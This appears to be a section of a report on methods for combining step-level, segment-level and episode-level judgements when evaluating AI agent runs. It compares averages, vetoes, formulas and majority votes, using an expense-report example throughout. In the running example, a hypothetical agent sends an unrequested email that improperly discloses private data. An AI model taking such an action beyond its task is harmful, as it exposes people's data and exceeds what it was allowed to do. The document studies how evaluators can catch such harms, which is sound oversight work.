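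## Ways of combining judgements of steps, segments and episodes

A form with one question per requirement or step produces a list of answers. The employee needs a rule for combining these answers to decide whether to use the expense report and whether to let the agent prepare the next one.

### Five rules applied to the expense report

Suppose a reviewer flags two of the sixty steps, the wrong exchange rate at step 23 and the email at step 44. The reviewer also scores the six segments 8, 8, 3, 8, 2 and 8 out of ten. Five of the sixty steps are consequential, meaning they send, submit, delete or pay for something. The table compares the result with what it would have been if the agent had not sent the email and the fifth segment had scored 8.

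| Rule | With the email | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the step labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Weighted mean, with consequential steps counting ten times | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lowest segment score | 2 | 3 |
| Veto on improper disclosure | Fail | Pass |
| Separate reports | Report correct, one repaired mistake, one improper disclosure | Report correct, one repaired mistake |

The mean hardly registers the email. Even an episode with one disastrous step and 59 good ones scores 59/60, or 0.98.

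Weighting the steps helps, but the right weight depends on the length of the episode. If the pass mark is 0.9, one bad step has to count about 7 times as much as an ordinary step to fail an episode of 60 steps, and about 67 times as much to fail one of 600. Deducting a fixed number of points for each fault avoids this problem, but a long episode can then fail because trivial faults add up.

Scoring an episode by its lowest rating stops good work from compensating for bad, but it also picks out the rater's harshest error. Suppose every segment deserves an 8 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, as in the earlier six-segment example. The lowest of six ratings will average about 6.2, and the lowest of sixty about 4.7. Longer or more finely divided episodes therefore get lower scores even when the work is equally good.

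A veto works only for harms that someone thought to list. Reporting the results separately loses the least information and suits readers who make different decisions, since the employee cares about the document and an administrator cares about the mailbox. But anyone who has to choose one of ten agents will still combine the results, if only in their head.

### How a veto multiplies false alarms

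A veto is sensitive to every mistaken flag. If a rater wrongly flags a harmless step with probability f, and the errors are independent, the share of faultless episodes that the veto rejects is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where n is the number of steps checked. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and 60 steps, that is 70%. Requiring two independent raters to flag the same step reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.04% per step and the share of rejected episodes to about 2%. But if each rater catches a truly disastrous step 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time.

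| Flags needed for a veto | Steps checked | Faultless episodes rejected | Disastrous steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60 | 70% | 80% |
| Both of two raters | 60 | 2% | 64% |
| Two of three raters | 60 | 7% | 90% |
| One rater | 5 consequential steps | 10% | 80% |
| Two of three raters | 5 consequential steps | 0.6% | 90% |

Checking fewer steps and adding a third rater both help, provided that the disaster is among the steps checked. The difference is large when disasters are rare. If one episode in twenty contains a disaster, a single rater who can reject an episode over any of its 60 steps will reject about 714 episodes in a thousand, 667 of them faultless. If three raters check only the consequential steps and two must agree to reject, they will reject about 50, 6 of them faultless.

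These figures assume that false alarms are independent across raters and steps. If half of the false alarms come from steps that mislead every rater, the veto will reject at least 45% of faultless 60-step episodes, however many raters have to agree. But if one rater's false alarms come in runs of six, because each misunderstanding affects several steps, they fall in fewer episodes and the rejection rate drops from 70% to about 18%.

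### Formula or overall impression

Psychologists have long studied whether people should combine pieces of information by a fixed rule or by judgement. Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction set off much of this research. The Apgar score uses a simple fixed rule. Hospital staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and add up the points.

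*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, compared experts' and formulas' predictions of how well applicants would do at work or in education. It covered 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts always had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often more. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the later result.

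| Result predicted | Formula | Expert's overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, those correlations mean that using the formula would identify the better of two applicants about 65% of the time, and using the expert's judgement about 59%, if scores and performance are normally distributed. The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. Some formulas had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people they then predicted. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five kinds of result, but the experts did not outperform it on any of them.

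Experts predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they weigh the same information differently from one case to the next. A formula that uses an expert's own average weights tends to predict better than the expert. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the weights needn't be very precise, so long as each piece of information counts in the right direction.

The standard objection is that a formula misses unusual cases. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction. A related objection is that jobs change and leave the formula out of date. Kuncel and colleagues know of no evidence that this has happened in a way that would favour experts, and they argue that experts could supply new weights for the formula instead of judging each case. They also cite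 research in which experts' departures from the best formula added almost no accuracy.

That reply is less convincing for agents. The email is a broken-leg case for any formula that counts only correct totals and completed subgoals. The studies measured the average accuracy of predictions across applicants, which provides little evidence about rare disasters. They could also compare each prediction with a later result, whereas no later measurement settles whether sending the draft was acceptable. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to combine routine scores in the same way every time, but it can't show which harms should override the total.

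Exceptions are also worth allowing only if they are rare. If a formula is right on 90 of 100 episodes and a reviewer overrules it on ten, accuracy improves only if the formula was wrong on at least six of those ten. An evaluator can check this by requiring a written reason for each override and having someone else judge a sample of the overrides.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) proposes a compromise. Decision-makers list a handful of qualities in advance, score each one on its own evidence, and only then discuss the decision as a whole. In a company takeover, for example, the team rates how strongly the facts about hidden liabilities argue for or against the deal, leaving aside how much liabilities matter. The board reviews the rating for each quality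 in turn and holds back general comments until it has seen them all.

The idea came from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman had them give separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sense of duty. The plain average of the six scores predicted performance better. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave *after* scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

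This suggests that a reviewer of the expense report should score accuracy, privacy and efficiency before giving an overall verdict, and that this final verdict is worth keeping. The article has less evidence for the wider procedure. It describes a venture capital firm whose members believed the method saved time and improved several investments, but says that measuring its effect will take years.

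The procedure makes an exception for facts that settle the matter on their own. When a team is considering a takeover, for example, evidence of accounting fraud ends the discussion, and the team should examine such make-or-break questions first. The same kind of veto would apply to an email that discloses private data.

Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights for the remaining scores, partly because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. This suggests that a formula would meet resistance, but it doesn't show that judgement is more accurate. Someone who compares hundreds of agent runs has less need for a board's approval, and the findings on hiring support using a fixed rule there. For a single decision about whether to give an agent access to a company's accounts, discussing the separate scores may be more practical.

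### When majorities contradict each other

When there are several reviewers, the order in which their judgements are combined also matters. Suppose an episode passes only if it meets three conditions, and three reviewers judge the expense report as follows.

| | Report correct? | Data kept private? | Instructions followed? | Episode passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
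| Reviewer B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, two of the three reviewers find that the episode meets it, yet all three would fail the episode. Each reviewer is consistent. The contradiction arises because a different pair forms the majority on each condition.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant may be liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If one of three judges doubts the contract and another doubts the breach, two judges accept each point, but only one finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent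 set of individual judgements, treats all voters alike, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Their theorem was the first in what Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls a long list of such results.

With step labels, the order in which judgements are combined is likely to matter in practice. Suppose one flagged step fails a run, and reviewer A flags only step 23, B only step 44 and C only step 52. A majority vote on each step clears every step, so the run passes. If each reviewer first reaches a verdict on the whole run, all three fail it. In the study by In and colleagues, more than half of the flagged steps were flagged by only one of the three experts, so the two orders could often give different verdicts.

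The size of the unit can also change the result. Suppose all three reviewers think the agent mishandled the currency conversion, but A blames step 23, B step 25 and C step 28. Under a majority vote, every step passes, but the segment fails unanimously. The segment vote is more sensible here, because the reviewers agree about the fault and differ only about where to record it.

An evaluator therefore has to give priority to votes on either the parts or the whole. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on the method. They list considerations such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. Agent evaluators can choose the method before they see any labels, so that they can't pick the one that produces the verdict they prefer.

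### Which vote finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two methods by accuracy. In their model, an odd number of voters judge two conditions, and a candidate should pass only by meeting both. Every voter has the same chance p of being right about each condition, and all errors are independent. For three voters, the chance that the majority is right about one condition is

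M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer is right about each condition 80% of the time, the majority vote on a given condition is right with probability M = 0.896, and the votes on both conditions are right with probability M², or 80%. When reviewers vote only on the whole episode, a majority of them is right about both conditions 70% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz call being right about both conditions reaching the truth for the right reasons. By this standard, voting on each condition is always at least as good as voting on the whole episode.

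A vote on the whole run can also be right by accident. A reviewer who overlooks the email but wrongly believes that the totals are off will still correctly reject the run. With such accidents included, the formulas give these results for three reviewers.

| Chance that a reviewer is right about a condition | Episodes that meet each condition | Correct verdicts, voting on each condition | Correct verdicts, voting on the whole |
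|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 82.3% | 74.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 80% | 30% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 71.0% | 73.4% |

Voting on each condition usually works better than voting on the whole episode. Voting on the whole episode can work better when there are few reviewers, they are often wrong, or most episodes fail, because rejections made for the wrong reason are then common and usually correct. Such rejections are of little use to a developer, though, who would look for a fault in the totals instead of the email.

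These percentages give all errors equal weight. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, three votes on the whole episode wrongly pass 7% of episodes that fail exactly one condition, compared with 9% for votes on each condition, but they wrongly reject 30% of good episodes instead of 20%. If 90% of episodes meet each condition, voting on the whole episode is better only if a wrong pass does more than about 18 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is conceivable for an agent that can move money but unlikely for one that formats slides.

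A halo effect would tend to make reviewers right about both conditions or wrong about both, so the two methods would give the same verdict more often.

### Rules in use

Existing evaluations combine judgements in different ways. To turn sentence ratings into a verdict on a medical answer, Bologna and colleagues failed the answer for correctness if any sentence was incorrect, but passed it for relevance if any sentence was relevant. Both rules make sense, because one false statement can harm a patient and one sentence can answer the question. However, both make the verdict depend on the answer's length. If 97% of sentences are correct and errors are independent, 83% of six-sentence answers pass for correctness, compared with 69% of twelve-sentence answers.

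The desktop tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* show that the rule can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93.2% of the feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%, but Opus completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.4% for Luna. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Opus missed about 60% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Luna missed about 27%. A user who can finish the job by hand might therefore prefer Luna, while one who needs it done without help might prefer Opus. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model, so its judgements may be biased towards Luna.

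Rosset and colleagues report process and outcome separately. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, leaving out any criterion that turned out not to apply. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. On one set of web tasks, their automated judge passed 63.5% of GPT-5's runs on process but only 39.9% on outcome. Averaging the two scores would hide whether the agent or its environment needed attention.

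Their rule against penalizing the same error more than once can change the process score considerably. Suppose a scoring guide for the expense report gives 2 points for finding the rate, 3 for the conversion, 2 for the total and 3 for submitting the form, and the agent finds the wrong rate and never corrects it. The agent scores 3 out of 10 if it loses the points for the rate and every result that depends on it, and 8 if it loses points only for the original mistake. The higher score describes the agent's competence better, while the lower one is closer to how much of the report the employee would have to redo.

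An unrequested side effect nearly always makes the run's outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness. The misdirected email would therefore count fully against the outcome, even though the submitted document is correct. When several people judge the same run, the majority decides the outcome, and the process score is the median, which one very harsh or lenient rater can't move far.

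Taking the share of "yes" answers is simpler than using a points system, but Huynh and colleagues note that it ignores that some questions matter more than others. They suggest this is one reason the shares agreed poorly with people's overall ratings of AI-written responses.

### A mixed design for the expense report

Suppose a company wants to evaluate 100 runs like the expense report, each with 60 steps, five of them consequential. Before anyone reads a run, the company writes down the subgoals, the harms that trigger a veto and the rules for combining the scores. The plan below uses a different unit for each question.

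| Task | Raters and time | Hours for 100 runs | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the submitted report against the receipts | One person, 15 minutes per run | 25 | Pass or fail, reported separately |
| Judge the five consequential steps | Two people, 10 minutes each per run | 33 | Veto if both flag the same step |
| Settle disagreements about those steps | A third person, 15 minutes, in about 20 runs | 5 | Majority of three on each step |
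| Read the whole run, score each subgoal, flag other harm, then rate the process overall | Two people, one hour each, in 20 randomly chosen runs | 40 | Mean of the subgoal scores, with the overall rating beside it |

The mixed design would take about 103 hours in total. Having two people read every run would take 200 hours, and labelling every step at the pace of *OSWorld-Pro* would take about 1,800. One person could read all the runs in 100 hours, so the mixed design saves no time over a single reader, but its judgements of the steps that can do serious harm would be more reliable. With the error rates assumed earlier, it would wrongly veto 0.6% of faultless runs and catch 90% of disastrous consequential steps, whereas a single reader with a veto over the same steps would wrongly reject 10% of faultless runs and catch 80% of those steps.

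The example run passes the check against the receipts. Two reviewers judge step 44 from the employee's request, the access rules and the steps leading up to it. If they disagree, the third reviewer decides without seeing their answers. After a veto, the employee could still use the report, but the agent would need approval before sending another email. The repaired exchange rate wouldn't trigger a veto, and would lower the currency subgoal's score only slightly if the run were one of the 20 read in full.

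Several of these choices rest on evidence:

- Studies of essays, lessons and speaking tests found that a second rater usually improves reliability more than a second judgement from the same person.
- Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias are the reason for giving the receipts to someone else and hiding the end of the run from those who judge the consequential steps.
- Reviewers of translations accepted planted errors, so the third person shouldn't see the earlier flags.
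- The hour for a full reading matches the pace of In and colleagues' experts.
- The army interviews support scoring the subgoals before giving an overall rating, though more weakly, because the task was so different.

Other choices depend on the company's judgement because no study can settle them, such as which harms deserve a veto and how many delayed reports are worth accepting to prevent one disclosure. Reading one run in five in full is a compromise to stay within the budget. The times of 10 and 15 minutes and the error rates of 2% and 20% are guesses.

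A pilot study could replace some of the guesses with measurements. If the company inserted a misdirected email into 50 otherwise sound runs, it could estimate each reviewer's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. Another 50 faultless runs would give each reviewer 250 harmless consequential steps to judge, enough to distinguish a 2% false-alarm rate from a 10% rate.

The weakest part of the design is the list of consequential steps, because a harmful action missing from the list gets no veto check. The 20 full readings are meant to find such actions. They have an 88% chance of including an unlisted kind of harm that occurs in 10% of runs, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in 1%, so the company would need to keep reading random runs after the agent goes into use.
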